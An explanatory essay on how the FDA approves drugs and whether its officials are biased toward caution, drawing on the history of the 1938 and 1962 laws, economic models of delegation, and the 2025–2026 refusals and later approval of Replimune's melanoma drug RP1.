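# FDA drug approval as delegation to a cautious regulator

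## How the FDA decides whether a drug may be sold

A company may not sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a federal agency, has approved it. The company must supply the evidence. Congress made this rule but leaves each decision to the agency's doctors, statisticians, chemists and other specialists, who can judge the evidence in a way that few legislators could.

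People have argued for decades over how well the agency uses this power. In *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977), the political scientist David Seidman divided the critics into those who thought drugs reached the market too readily and those who thought the FDA rejected them too readily. He saw "no obvious way to decide who is right". To follow the dispute, a reader needs to know how a drug gets from the laboratory to the pharmacy and how two drug disasters gave the FDA its present powers.

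### From animal tests to a decision

A company first tests a candidate drug in the laboratory and on animals. It generally uses at least two species, including a rodent, because a drug may affect species differently. According to the FDA's *Drug Development and Review Definitions*, these tests measure how much of the drug reaches the blood, how the body breaks it down, how toxic the drug and its breakdown products are, and how quickly they leave the body.

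Next the company needs permission to give the drug to people. Federal law bars an unapproved drug from crossing state lines, and the company will probably want to ship it to doctors in many states, so it files an investigational new drug application asking the FDA for an exemption for the trial. The application contains the animal results, manufacturing details and a plan for each trial. The FDA has 30 days to review it. If officials think the risk to participants is unreasonable, or think they know too little about it, they can impose a clinical hold, which delays or stops the trial. According to *Step 3*, an FDA guide to clinical research for patients, holds are rare, and the agency more often sends comments meant to improve the trial. A separate committee at the hospital or research institution, the institutional review board, checks that participants understand what they are joining and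 have consented in writing.

Trials then usually run in three phases, for which the same guide gives typical figures:

| Phase | Participants | Length | Main purpose | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100, often healthy volunteers | Several months | Find a tolerable dose and the immediate side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Gather more safety data and plan phase 3 | About 33% |
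| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Show whether the drug helps, and catch rarer or slower side effects | About 25–30% |

Multiplied together, those shares imply that of every hundred drugs entering phase 1, six or seven get through phase 3.

A company with good results files a new drug application, which contains the reports of all its studies, the proposed label and a description of how it will make the drug. The FDA takes up to 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review. If it is, the agency takes another 6 to 10 months to reach a decision, according to the FDA's *Step 4*. A medical officer and a statistician review the clinical data, a pharmacologist reviews the animal data, and supervisors check their work. Inspectors visit the factory and check trial sites for fabricated or withheld results. The agency may consult an advisory committee of outside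 experts and a patient representative on difficult questions, but it does not have to follow their advice. The review team makes a recommendation, and a senior official decides.

Every drug has side effects, so the FDA counts a drug as safe when its benefits appear to outweigh its known risks.

If the FDA does not approve the application, it sends the company a complete response letter. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Complete response letter to the applicant* (2012), the letter means that the FDA will not approve the application "in its present form", and it must describe the specific deficiencies. Before 2008 the agency sent either an "approvable" or a "not approvable" letter. It explained in the Federal Register's *Applications for Approval to Market a New Drug* (2008) that it wanted a more consistent and neutral way to tell companies its decision. The company can withdraw the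 application, ask for a hearing, or correct the faults and resubmit, perhaps after another trial, so many refusals are delays of uncertain length.

The FDA's review is a small part of the time it takes to develop a drug and get it approved. The FDA's case study *Drug Approval* puts laboratory and animal work at three to six years, human trials at six to seven years, and the review at six to twelve months. Even if officials could review an application overnight, patients would get the drug at most about a year sooner. Most of the wait comes earlier, while the company gathers the evidence it expects the FDA to require, so an agency's caution can delay a drug even when its review is quick.

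### The laws of 1938 and 1962

In 1937 a Tennessee company began selling Elixir Sulfanilamide, a new sulfa drug in a liquid form that would appeal to children. Nobody had tested the product, and its solvent was a toxic chemical related to antifreeze. More than 100 people died, many of them children. According to *Part II* of the FDA's official history, a bill to replace the weak drug law of 1906 had been stalled in Congress for five years, and public outcry over the deaths led Congress to pass it. President Franklin Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in June 1938.

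From then on, a manufacturer had to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. The official history calls this "pre-market approval", which is a little too strong. The company could sell the drug unless the FDA rejected its application within sixty days, as Seidman explains, and the grounds for rejection were limited. (The economist Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) gives 180 days, which was the longest the agency could take.)

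The act also left two large gaps. First, the FDA could not require evidence that a drug worked, although its officials gave some thought to efficacy when lives were at stake. Commissioner Larrick testified in 1964 that if the agency had used the dictionary meaning of "safety", it would have taken insulin and nitroglycerin off the market. Second, a company could give an unapproved drug to "qualified" investigators to test on people, and effectively nobody supervised them.

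Thalidomide, a sedative, came into the country through that second gap. In Europe, mothers who had taken it gave birth to deformed babies. In the United States, Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, blocked its sale, saying the company had not tested it adequately. President Kennedy later gave her a medal for distinguished government service. But the drug was already circulating as an experimental product. By Seidman's account, more than 2.5 million tablets had gone to 1,200 physicians, and about 20,000 patients had received it, 624 of them reportedly pregnant. American women who got the drug from domestic sources and took it in the first three months of pregnancy gave birth to ten deformed babies. Their doctors had no legal duty to tell them that the drug was experimental.

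The FDA had kept thalidomide off the market under the old law, but Congress still changed the law, partly because that success looked like luck. Seidman attributes it to chance and to dedication and courage that no system should count on. The case also drew attention to the weak evidence in many applications, much of it little better than testimonials, and to how poorly the procedure equipped officials to resist pressure from companies.

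The other part of the reason is that a reform was already pending. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings since 1959 on a different complaint, that companies charged high prices for new drugs of doubtful value and promoted them with exaggerated claims. Peltzman doubts that Congress would have acted on this complaint without thalidomide. This history explains why the law that followed is best known for requiring proof that drugs work, even though thalidomide was a failure of safety and no one had shown that it did not work as a sedative.

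The U.S. Congress's *Drug Amendments of 1962*, usually called the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, barred companies from selling a new drug without an approval in effect. The FDA has 180 days to approve an application or offer the company a hearing. If it misses that deadline, the drug stays off the market, whereas under the earlier law the company could begin selling it. The amendments also required companies to prove efficacy in addition to safety.

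The provisions on trials were a more direct response to thalidomide. The FDA could require animal tests before any human test, and could require each investigator to sign a promise to supervise the patients and not pass the drug on to others. An investigator had to tell patients that a drug was experimental and get their consent, unless the investigator thought this was not feasible or was against the patient's interests. The FDA could also withdraw an approval on wider grounds when new evidence emerged.

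Drug applications were getting longer before the 1962 amendments and kept getting longer afterwards. According to figures Seidman quotes, the drug maker Parke-Davis filed 27 pages for one product in 1938, 430 for another in 1958, 12,370 for a contraceptive in 1962 and about 72,000 for the anaesthetic ketamine in 1968. These were different kinds of drug, and the amendments did not pass until October 1962, so the law cannot account for all of the increase. The number of new drugs reaching the market fell steeply over the same decade, and economists have disputed the cause ever since.

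### What counts as proof

The 1962 law requires the FDA to refuse a drug that lacks "substantial evidence" that it will have the effect its maker claims. Congress defined the phrase as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts that would allow such experts to "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug will work as labeled. A well-controlled investigation can separate the drug's effect from other influences, such as a disease that improves by itself or a patient who feels better for having received a pill. Investigators usually do this by assigning patients at random to the drug or to a comparison group. Because the FDA judges a drug against its maker's own claim, the drug need not be better than those already on sale.

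This definition does not specify how large a trial must be or how sure the experts must be, so someone has to decide both for each drug. A statistical consultant to the FDA told Seidman that none of the tests the consultant examined would pass if the agency applied the highest standards.

For a long time the FDA read the plural "investigations" as requiring two trials. Congress amended the definition in 1997 so that the agency may accept one such trial together with "confirmatory evidence", meaning support from another source, such as trials of the same drug in a related disease. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *One and Done*, the FDA's leaders announced in February 2026 that one trial plus confirmatory evidence was now the default. In June the FDA issued a draft guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), which leaves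 the statute unchanged. Another law firm's summary, Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), notes that the agency had already approved many drugs on a single trial, so the change in practice may be smaller than it sounds. Even when a drug meets the standard, the FDA must also find that its benefits outweigh its risks.

### What Congress hands over, and the two ways to be wrong

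Political scientists and economists call the party that hands over a decision the principal, and the better-informed party that makes it the delegate (or, in much of the literature, the agent). In drug approval, Congress, acting for the public, is the principal and the FDA is the delegate.

Congress delegates to the FDA the judgment of whether each drug's trials were good enough and whether its benefits are worth the risks. Congress can still change the statute, and has done so several times. It also controls the agency's budget, which has included fees from drug companies since a 1992 law, and can call officials to hearings. The Senate confirms or rejects the president's choice of commissioner. Formally, the statute gives the power to the Secretary who heads the health department, and the FDA exercises it on the Secretary's behalf. The 1962 law made one exception, for suspending an approval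 at once because of an imminent hazard to public health. Only the Secretary or an acting Secretary may do this, and Congress wrote that the power "shall not be delegated". A company that loses can appeal the FDA's order to a federal appeals court.

The FDA can err by approving a drug that does more harm than good, as thalidomide would have done, or by refusing or delaying one that does more good than harm. Seidman quotes an American Medical Association spokesman who warned that keeping a valuable drug off the market during long trials could lead to more deaths than precise knowledge of its side effects would prevent.

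Both definitions depend on what a drug is for. An FDA lawyer told Seidman that if thalidomide cured leukaemia, it would be on the market. They also depend on adding up effects across patients, though the same drug may help some people and injure others. For this reason, two FDA critics, William Wardell and Louis Lasagna, argued that doctors should weigh the risks for each patient instead of an agency deciding for everyone.

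Many writers call the two mistakes "Type I" and "Type II" errors, but different writers use these labels in opposite senses. In statistics, a Type I error means rejecting a starting assumption that is true. A drug trial starts from the assumption that the drug does nothing, so a Type I error is a false sign of benefit, which can lead to a mistaken approval. Arnold & Porter use the term this way when they report that the FDA expects trials to control "type I error". A writer who starts from the assumption that the drug is good will use "Type I" for a mistaken refusal.

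### Who leads the agency now

As of December 2026, the FDA's acting commissioner is Sara Brenner, a physician and former deputy commissioner. The agency has had no permanent commissioner since Marty Makary resigned in May. Kyle Diamantas, a lawyer who had been the agency's top food official, filled in until early December. President Trump nominated Heidi Overton for the permanent post but withdrew the nomination on 16 November amid doubts about Senate support, according to BioSpace's *Sara Brenner to lead FDA again as Diamantas prepares to step down*.

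The FDA could have a succession of temporary leaders until Trump's term ends, according to CBS News in *Trump administration names Dr. Sara Brenner, an RFK Jr. ally*, because acting heads can typically serve 210 days and Democrats take control of the Senate in January. Bill Cassidy, the Republican who chairs the Senate health committee, worried that short-term administrators would probably be more open to influence from the health secretary than a permanent commissioner. An agency head can affect individual decisions as well as general policy. In April 2025, during an earlier period in the FDA's leadership, Brenner directed vaccine officials to delay a widely expected approval decision on Novavax's COVID-19 vaccine, which the agency approved the following month with new restrictions.

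## Why officials may fear approving a bad drug more than refusing a good one

People who think the FDA refuses too many drugs usually blame its officials' incentives, not malice. They argue that an official can expect public blame for approving a harmful drug but none for refusing a good one, so a sensible official will lean towards refusing. If they are right, Congress, the principal, has a delegate with a caution bias, meaning one who gives mistaken approvals more weight, relative to mistaken refusals, than Congress would on the public's behalf.

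This argument combines three claims that people often treat as one: officials are blamed more for approving a bad drug than for refusing a good one, they respond to that blame, and their decisions are therefore too strict. Each claim could be true without the next. Officials might know that nobody will thank them for speed and still judge every drug on its evidence. Fear of blame might also influence them, yet their decisions could still be about right if companies push just as hard for approval.

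### The invisible graveyard

When a new heart drug injures people, the patients can be identified, and their doctors may trace the injury to the drug. If the FDA instead turns down a drug that would have prevented heart attacks, people go on having them as before. Some would have died even with the drug, so no one can say which deaths it would have prevented, and most of the families never learn that it existed. The economist Alexander Tabarrok has popularised the term "invisible graveyard" for the people who die for lack of such drugs.

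In *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, Tabarrok and a fellow economist, Daniel Klein, compare what officials face after each kind of error. When a drug kills a child, reporters interview the parents, and blame falls on the company, the officials who approved the drug and perhaps the doctor. The officials are immune from lawsuits, but a congressional hearing or a television exposé can still damage their careers. When a child dies for lack of a drug that the FDA has not allowed, the parents probably don't know it. If they find out and ask, the agency can reply that it must hold an unproven drug until it has settled the safety questions, and hardly anyone outside the agency has the information to contradict it.

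Milton and Rose Friedman had made much the same case in *Free to Choose* (1980), a popular defence of free markets. They asked readers to imagine being an official whose name would be on every front page if they approved another thalidomide. If the official instead refused a drug that would have saved many lives, the people it would have saved would not be around to protest. The Friedmans concluded that even an official with the best intentions would reject or postpone good drugs.

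Klein and Tabarrok add that mistaken approvals tend to get corrected, because doctors use the drug, see the harm and report it. After a mistaken refusal, nobody takes the drug, so there is no such evidence unless doctors in another country are using it.

Unlike patients, a company always knows when the FDA has refused its drug, and it has every reason to object. Critics of the agency say companies stay silent because they depend on it. According to an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, manufacturers usually run extra tests rather than alarm their investors or antagonise an agency that will judge their next product. Going to court has not looked promising either. Klein and Tabarrok quote Vincent Kleinfeld, a lawyer who had worked both for the government and in private practice. He wrote in 1970 that not one judge in a hundred would rule against the FDA once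 it had called a product dangerous.

The best-known testimony that officials are blamed more for approving drugs than for refusing them comes from Alexander Schmidt, then the FDA's commissioner. In a speech to the National Press Club in October 1974, he said he could not find a single case in the agency's history of a congressional committee investigating a failure to approve a drug, while hearings to criticise approvals had been too frequent to count. Schmidt thought the staff could only conclude that settling a controversy by approving the drug would probably lead to an investigation and that refusing it would not. He was answering the agency's critics and had reason to stress the pressure on the staff, but his claim about hearings could be checked against the public record, which makes it better evidence than a complaint about how the job felt.

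Rewards may have favored caution as much as punishments did. *Drug Approvals and Deadly Delays*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, another free-market group, quotes a commentary saying that Frances Kelsey's colleagues would have learned from the medal she received for refusing to approve thalidomide that they would get no credit for saving lives by acting quickly.

The claim that officials are blamed more for approving a bad drug than for refusing a good one has good support for the 1960s and 1970s, but its advocates concede an exception. Klein and Tabarrok write that the FDA drew some criticism for withholding drugs when the patients were organised and vocal, above all in the AIDS epidemic. The Cato Institute's *Failed FDA Reform* presents vocal interest groups as the only way patients could hurry the agency.

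### From blame to decisions

It is harder to show that fear of blame affects officials' decisions, because an official who refuses a drug out of fear will give the same scientific reasons as one who believes the drug should be refused. The most direct evidence is an anecdote from Henry Miller, a physician who worked at the FDA from 1979 to 1994 and became one of its most persistent critics.

In the early 1980s Miller led the team that reviewed human insulin made with recombinant DNA. The average review then took more than two and a half years, but the team was ready to recommend approval four months after the company applied. According to the account Klein and Tabarrok quote, Miller's supervisor agreed that the data were compelling but refused to sign. If anything went wrong, the supervisor argued, "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly."

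In this account, an official clearly weighed blame separately from evidence, but the account is one former employee's recollection, published some two decades later in a book attacking the agency. The FDA approved the insulin in October 1982, about five months after the application, so the supervisor's refusal can have delayed diabetics' access by only a few weeks. Miller regards the episode as typical. As an example of the opposite mistake, Miller gives the swine flu vaccine of 1976, which caused temporary paralysis in a small number of people and led to public denunciation of the officials who had allowed it. Miller writes that officials decide defensively after such an experience, even with lifetime tenure in the civil service.

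Long reviews, which critics have also treated as a symptom of fear, can result from a shortage of staff. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) studied 843 new drug applications that companies submitted between 1977 and 2000. Review times fell by 3.3 months for every 100 extra staff at the FDA. The number of staff seemed to matter much more than whether Congress or the companies paid for them. Other things about the agency were changing as staffing rose, so the figure does not isolate the effect of adding staff. It is still hard to reconcile with the view that applications wait mainly because officials are afraid to approve them.

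### A reputation before several audiences

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist and that study's first author, has developed the main rival to the invisible graveyard account. He agrees that FDA officials worry about criticism, but disagrees about who criticises them. In Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), he remarks that "reputation turns out to be a very big incentive for agencies".

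In *Reputation and Power* (2010), his history of the FDA, Carpenter argues that the agency's power rests on what several audiences believe about it. Members of Congress, doctors, scientists, drug companies, patients and reporters all watch it, and they want different things. Accepting a sloppy trial may hurt its reputation with scientists, but insisting on a perfect one may hurt its reputation with patients who are dying. An official protecting that reputation has to consider both risks, and the damage from delay varies from one disease to another.

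*Protection without Capture* (Carpenter 2004) models drug approval as an optimal stopping problem, in which someone must decide when to stop gathering information and act. At any moment the regulator can approve the drug or wait and learn more. Approval is hard to undo, because withdrawing a drug means publicly admitting a mistake, so the regulator has reason to wait while much remains unknown. But waiting brings political pressure, which varies by disease. The regulator approves when what it might still learn is no longer worth that pressure.

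Two drugs with equally good evidence can therefore get different treatment if one is for a disease with well-organised patients. Carpenter's title refers to a further result, that large companies may do better at the FDA even though they have not captured it, that is, bent it to serve their interests.

The main test of the idea is Carpenter's *Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs, and FDA Drug Approval* (2002). It uses duration analysis, a statistical method for explaining how long something takes to happen, to relate the FDA's review time for each drug to the politics of the disease it treated. Approval came sooner when the disease's richest patient organisation had more money and when the media covered the disease more. Approval time also varied with the number of patient groups, but more groups did not always mean faster approval.

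Those findings fit a mild version of the graveyard argument, in which refusal is safe for officials only when nobody is watching, better than a version in which it is always safe. If delay carried no risk for officials, the wealth of a patients' association should not affect how quickly they approve a drug. But diseases with rich advocates and plenty of press coverage may also differ from others in how deadly they are or how many treatments they have, and a statistical study can adjust for such differences only as far as its author can measure them. Approval times also can't show whether the FDA moved too fast for the organised patients or too slowly for the others.

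Pressure to approve drugs can come from others besides patients. In *Innovation Politics at the FDA* (2026), the law professor Daniel Aaron observes that companies are so central to developing drugs that people can portray anyone who challenges the companies as being against patients. He sees this as an obstacle to officials and scholars who want to stand up to the industry. This is nearly the opposite of the situation the Friedmans described.

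### Avoiding complaints, or disliking weak evidence

Economists have studied the same behaviour in other agencies. *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver 2009) models officials who want to do a good job but also want outsiders to think they are competent. The title comes from an older phrase for regulators who act to minimise complaints.

Leaver's example is a state commission that sets electricity prices. The commissioner must choose whether to be tough or generous towards a power company. She should be tough if the company's costs are low and generous if they are high, but only the company knows its costs for certain. The commissioner sees a signal of them, and able commissioners get more accurate signals. She gains a fixed satisfaction W if she decides correctly. She also gains δμ, where μ is the probability outsiders assign to her being able and δ is how much she cares about their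 opinion.

The company announces in advance that it will publicise any tough decision that turns out wrong and keep quiet about everything else. An able commissioner does not mind, because she is usually right and a tough decision that survives scrutiny makes her look good. A less able one can avoid exposure by being generous, since no one will expose a generous mistake. But if she were always generous, outsiders would take any tough decision as proof of ability, and she would then want to make one. So she sometimes follows her signal and sometimes decides generously regardless of it, and the public gets too many generous decisions. This bias grows as δ rises relative to W.

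To test this, Leaver compared power companies across American states whose commissioners serve terms of different lengths. When a company's costs fall, the commission ought to open a review and lower prices, which the company will resent. If fear of complaints discourages these reviews, commissioners with longer terms should open more of them, because they have less reason to worry about their next job. If companies were instead buying commissioners' favour, longer terms should lead to fewer reviews, because companies would gain more from influencing a commissioner who stays longer.

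The data supported the idea that regulators fear complaints. In the 2007 working paper, Leaver estimated that lengthening regulators' terms from five years to six raised the yearly chance of a review by about 12 percentage points where operating costs were lowest and had no effect where they were highest. Longer terms were also associated with slightly lower household bills.

That is better evidence that officials respond to blame than anything in the literature on drug approval, but it concerns electricity and does not directly support the claim that the FDA is too strict. In Leaver's model, officials favour whoever can expose their mistakes. A drug company knows more about its product than anyone else and suffers when the FDA refuses it, so the model applied directly implies an agency that approves drugs too easily. The model explains how unequal complaints distort decisions, but it implies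 a strict FDA only if one also assumes that injured patients, reporters and congressional committees complain more loudly than companies do.

Canice Prendergast, an economist at the University of Chicago, suggests a cause of caution other than fear. Government agencies can rarely pay people by results, so they depend on staff who care about the work. *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* (2007) shows that the principal often does best by hiring people whose preferences differ from its own. Sometimes they should be more sympathetic than the principal to the people they deal with, as a social worker might be, and sometimes more hostile, as a tax inspector might be. In drug review, this could mean that Congress is better served by an official who distrusts companies, because that official will search harder for flaws in a trial. Prendergast also finds that the people who volunteer for such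 jobs tend to include both those the principal most wants and those it least wants.

If officials are cautious because cautious people take the job, protecting them from hearings and bad press will not make them less cautious. Congress may also want some of this caution if it thought the matter through.

Even when officials are not cautious, some good drugs may be refused partly because of how much testing companies choose to do. Carpenter and Ting, in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (2007), model a regulator that knows less than the company and can only accept or veto what the company submits. The company decides how much testing to do before submitting. When testing is short, mistaken refusals should cluster among small companies, for which trials are a heavier burden, and mistaken approvals among large ones. When testing is long, the pattern reverses.

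### RP1, a refusal that everybody noticed

The FDA's recent refusal of RP1 can be used to check the claim that refusals go unseen. RP1 is a herpes virus that Replimune, a small American company, engineered to destroy tumours. Doctors inject it into melanoma, a skin cancer, and also give the patient Opdivo, a drug that helps the immune system attack cancer. Replimune tested the combination on 140 people whose advanced melanoma had grown despite treatment with Opdivo or a similar drug. According to Asianet Newsable's *FDA Staff Raise Concerns On Replimune’s Skin Cancer Drug* (2026), the company reported that 33.6% of them responded, meaning their tumours shrank by a set amount or disappeared, and that half of the responses lasted more than about two years. Replimune used this trial to apply for accelerated approval, which allows a company to sell a drug on early evidence while a later trial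 checks that patients benefit.

The FDA refused to approve Replimune's advanced melanoma drug in July 2025. Twenty-two researchers who had worked on the drug's trials signed an open letter asking the agency to reconsider, according to BioSpace's *Replimune’s advanced melanoma drug rebuffed by FDA for second time*. Cancer specialists also wrote to the commissioner, Marty Makary. An editorial in the Hindustan Times, *Drug Approvals Hit an FDA Wall*, accused the agency of killing therapies "under the false flag of raising scientific standards".

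In April 2026 the FDA refused to approve RP1 again and published the letter explaining why (FDA 2026). Every patient had received both RP1 and Opdivo, so nobody could tell how much RP1 had added. In 53% of the patients who responded, doctors were not tracking any uninjected tumour, so the shrinkage might have been a local effect of the injected drug rather than a sign that the immune system was attacking the cancer. Surgeons had cut tissue out of some tumours shortly before they were measured. Some patients had received further injections after their tumours grew but before the independent committee had decided whether the disease was advancing.

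The letter also described earlier warnings. In March 2021 officials had recommended a randomised trial and advised Replimune not to apply with results from a single-group trial. They later dropped their objection to an application, which they described as flexibility for patients with few options. For its second application, Replimune added an unplanned analysis of 40 patients from its next trial, a tenth of the number it planned to enrol.

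Doctors who had treated patients with RP1 objected that it would be unethical to give a comparison group Opdivo alone when it had already failed them. That is a fair objection to one trial design, but others were possible. Replimune's next trial compares RP1 plus Opdivo with whatever treatment the doctor would otherwise choose. A former FDA employee told CBS News, in *FDA blocked melanoma drug as confusion reigned under Makary*, that the company could arguably have found an ethical comparison. The former employee also thought the agency could have approved the drug provisionally, since the purpose of accelerated approval is to take a gamble.

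The second refusal brought more protest than the first. One oncologist told CBS News that RP1 might save as many as 2,500 of the roughly 8,500 Americans who die of melanoma each year, a figure that seems to count every patient whose tumour shrank as a life saved. Replimune announced it would dismiss more than half its staff. Its chief executive said patients would go without the treatment "Not because the medicine failed. Because the system did", in a statement reprinted by Pharmacy Times (2026). The Senate Finance Committee questioned Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, about the decision, and he said that every panel had voted against the drug. Oncologists disputed this, saying that the first reviewers had favoured RP1 and that Vinay Prasad, who headed the FDA's biologics division, had overruled them, according to The New Republic's *RFK Jr. Faces Backlash Over FDA Rejection of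 Lifesaving Cancer Drug*. RTTNews' *Show Me The Money* (2026) reports that a senior member of that first team later said publicly that its clinical reviewers had found the evidence of RP1's contribution adequate "but leadership did not agree".

Prasad left the FDA on 1 May and Makary resigned later that month, after disputes that also involved flavoured vapes and an abortion drug. The agency and the company then agreed on a third application, again based on the trial of 140 patients. Staff reviewers still called its data "not interpretable", but on 30 July an advisory committee voted 10 to 3 in the drug's favour (BioSpace, *Third time's the charm for Replimune as melanoma drug earns FDA greenlight*). A week later the FDA (2026) granted accelerated approval. It now cited responses in 24% of the 91 patients it had evaluated, or about 22 people, lasting a median of 14 months. It also said it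 had considered the views of clinical experts and patient advocates.

Replimune delivered the first doses of the drug, under the name Tudriqev, on 6 October, and more than 15 institutions had prescribed it by the end of the month (Replimune, 2026). The company is still enrolling patients in the confirmatory trial, which will measure how long they live. Gardner (2026), in *Replimune rebounds to win FDA approval of melanoma drug*, expects results in late 2027. If the trial fails, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

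This refusal was visible, and a health secretary had to defend it in front of senators, so Schmidt's 1974 observation no longer strictly holds. But the patients the public could see were those who had taken RP1 in the trial and were alive. People who died of melanoma in the roughly fourteen months between the first refusal and the first delivery remain anonymous, which fits the graveyard argument. The survivors spoke for them, along with doctors who had seen the drug work and a company with nothing else close to market.

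Many refusals have no such spokesmen, and nobody could use an unnoticed refusal as a test case. RP1 therefore disproves the claim that refusals always go unnoticed, but it cannot show how often they do.

The case also casts some doubt on the idea that officials do whatever brings the least blame. In April 2026, after nine months of criticism for refusing the drug, they refused it again. Concern about the quality of the evidence explains this better than fear of a scandal, since the drug's side effects were mostly mild. Prasad, who was in charge, had long criticised trials without a comparison group, so the refusals may partly reflect his convictions, as Prendergast's theory would allow. The approval in August could be a response to pressure, as Carpenter's theory would suggest, but the leadership had also changed by then, and one case cannot separate the two explanations.

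### How much caution would be too much

Whether the FDA was wrong to refuse RP1 depends on whether RP1 works, and nobody will know that before the confirmatory trial results are available. The general claim that the agency is too strict is hard to judge for the same reason. An account of officials' motives cannot settle that claim without a standard for how much caution is right.

Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015) give a simple model in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*. Let i be the chance that a drug saves a patient who would otherwise die, and r the chance that it kills one who would otherwise live. Someone who wants the most survivors should accept the drug whenever i is greater than r. Someone who minds deaths caused by a drug more than deaths from going without it will give deaths caused by the drug a weight w above 1, and accept it only if i is greater than w × r. If w is 1.5, a drug that kills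 10% of patients must save more than 15%. A drug that killed 10 patients in a hundred and saved 12 would fail that test, and refusing it would mean two more deaths for every hundred people who could have taken it.

Viscusi and Zeckhauser would set w at 1. They think the FDA sets it higher, partly to avoid blame. But they also observe that many ordinary people regard a death from taking a drug as much worse than a death from not taking one. If the public's w is 1.5, an official who uses 1.5 is doing what the principal wants and has no caution bias, no matter how many people die as a result. A critic could still argue that the public is mistaken, but that is a different complaint from saying that officials are protecting themselves.

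Neither Schmidt's speech nor Miller's insulin story contains an estimate of w for the FDA or the public. Carpenter's approval times show that the pressure to approve varies between diseases, so the agency's effective w probably varies too. It could be too high for an obscure illness and too low for a famous one. Finding out would require measuring what patients gained and lost from the drugs the agency approved and from those it held back.

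## What is gained and lost by delegating to a cautious expert

Congress could remove any bias toward caution at the FDA by abolishing the agency's review and letting companies sell what they liked, but it would also lose the FDA's ability to tell good drugs from bad ones. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how biased the agency is and how much more it knows than Congress does. A simple model lets us compare the two.

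### The approval threshold

Suppose a drug is either good or bad, and an official who has read the trial results thinks it is good with probability p. Let a be the harm from approving a bad drug and b the loss from refusing a good one, both measured in the same unit, such as years of life lost.

If the official approves the drug, the expected harm is (1 − p) × a, because the drug is bad with probability 1 − p. If the official refuses it, the expected loss is p × b. Approving is the better choice when

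p × b > (1 − p) × a,

which rearranges to

p > a / (a + b).

The right-hand side is the approval threshold. When the two mistakes are equally bad, it is 0.5, so the official should approve any drug that is more likely to be good than bad. The threshold rises to 0.8 if a mistaken approval is four times as bad as a mistaken refusal, and falls to 0.2 if the reverse is true, as it might be for a deadly disease with no other treatment. The right threshold therefore differs between diseases, and researchers have calculated how strict the FDA should be for some of them.

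The formula comes from medicine, where doctors must decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *The threshold model revisited* credits the original model to Pauker and Kassirer, who asked at what probability of disease a doctor should be indifferent between treating and not treating. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives this probability as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. Replacing B with b and H with a gives the same threshold.

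A delegate with a caution bias acts as if a mistaken approval were k times as bad as the principal thinks it is, where k is greater than 1. The delegate's threshold is ka / (ka + b), which is always higher than the principal's. This k resembles the weight w that Viscusi and Zeckhauser put on deaths caused by a drug, but k measures only how much more weight the delegate gives a mistaken approval than the principal does. If the public itself gives those deaths extra weight, that weight belongs in a.

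### A hundred drugs

Suppose companies submit 100 drugs, and let a and b both equal 1, so each good drug approved counts as a gain of 1 and each bad one as a loss of 1. The FDA's experts can sort the drugs into 40 that each have a 90% chance of being good, 30 with a 70% chance and 30 with a 20% chance. Congress knows these proportions but cannot tell which drug belongs in which group.

| Who decides | Approval threshold | Drugs approved | Mistaken approvals | Mistaken refusals | Net gain |
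|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased expert | 0.5 | 70 | 13 | 6 | 44 |
| Delegate with k = 4 | 0.8 | 40 | 4 | 27 | 32 |
| Nobody: every drug goes on sale | None | 100 | 37 | 0 | 26 |
| Delegate with k = 10 | About 0.91 | 0 | 0 | 63 | 0 |

The unbiased expert approves the first two groups. On average, the 40 strongest drugs include 36 good ones and 4 bad ones, a net gain of 32, and the middle 30 include 21 good ones and 9 bad ones, a net gain of 12. The delegate with k = 4 rejects the middle group and so gives up its net gain of 12.

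Without an expert, Congress would have to treat all 100 drugs alike. Since 63 of them are good, it would do better to allow them all than to ban them all, and it would gain 26. Losing the expert therefore reduces Congress's gain by 18, while the expert's bias reduces it by 12, so Congress should keep the biased expert. But no drug reaches the threshold of a delegate with k = 10, so the result is the same as a ban on new drugs, and Congress would do better with no review at all.

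The loss comes in jumps because there are only three groups. Until k passes about 2.3, the delegate makes the same decisions as an unbiased expert. The loss is then 12 until k reaches 9, when it jumps to 44. If the drugs' chances varied more finely, the loss would start small and grow gradually, because the first drugs that an over-cautious delegate refuses are those barely worth approving.

The comparison with no review also depends on the mix of drugs. Suppose the 100 drugs' chances of being good were spread evenly between 0 and 100%. An unbiased expert would gain 25, a delegate with k = 4 would gain 16, and one with k = 10 would still gain about 8. Approving everything would gain nothing, since half the drugs would be bad. A delegate whose only bias is caution approves only drugs that the principal would also have approved, so it can never do worse than a complete ban. Extreme caution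 is worse than no review only when approving all the drugs would bring a substantial net gain.

### How much bias to put up with

Economists find much the same pattern when the delegated decision is how much to do. In *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, Jain and Roy (2026) analyse a head office that must choose the capacity of a new product line. A regional manager knows the local conditions, measured from 0 to 1, but always wants μ more capacity than head office does. Head office sets a cap in advance and lets the manager choose any capacity up to it.

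The bias then lowers head office's payoff by μ² − (4/3)μ³, for μ up to 0.5. Head office loses about a tenth of the value of the manager's knowledge when μ is 0.1, and half when μ is 0.25. When μ is 0.5 or more, head office may as well ignore the manager. For an agency that leans towards refusing, the equivalent of the cap would be a rule requiring it to approve any drug that met a stated standard.

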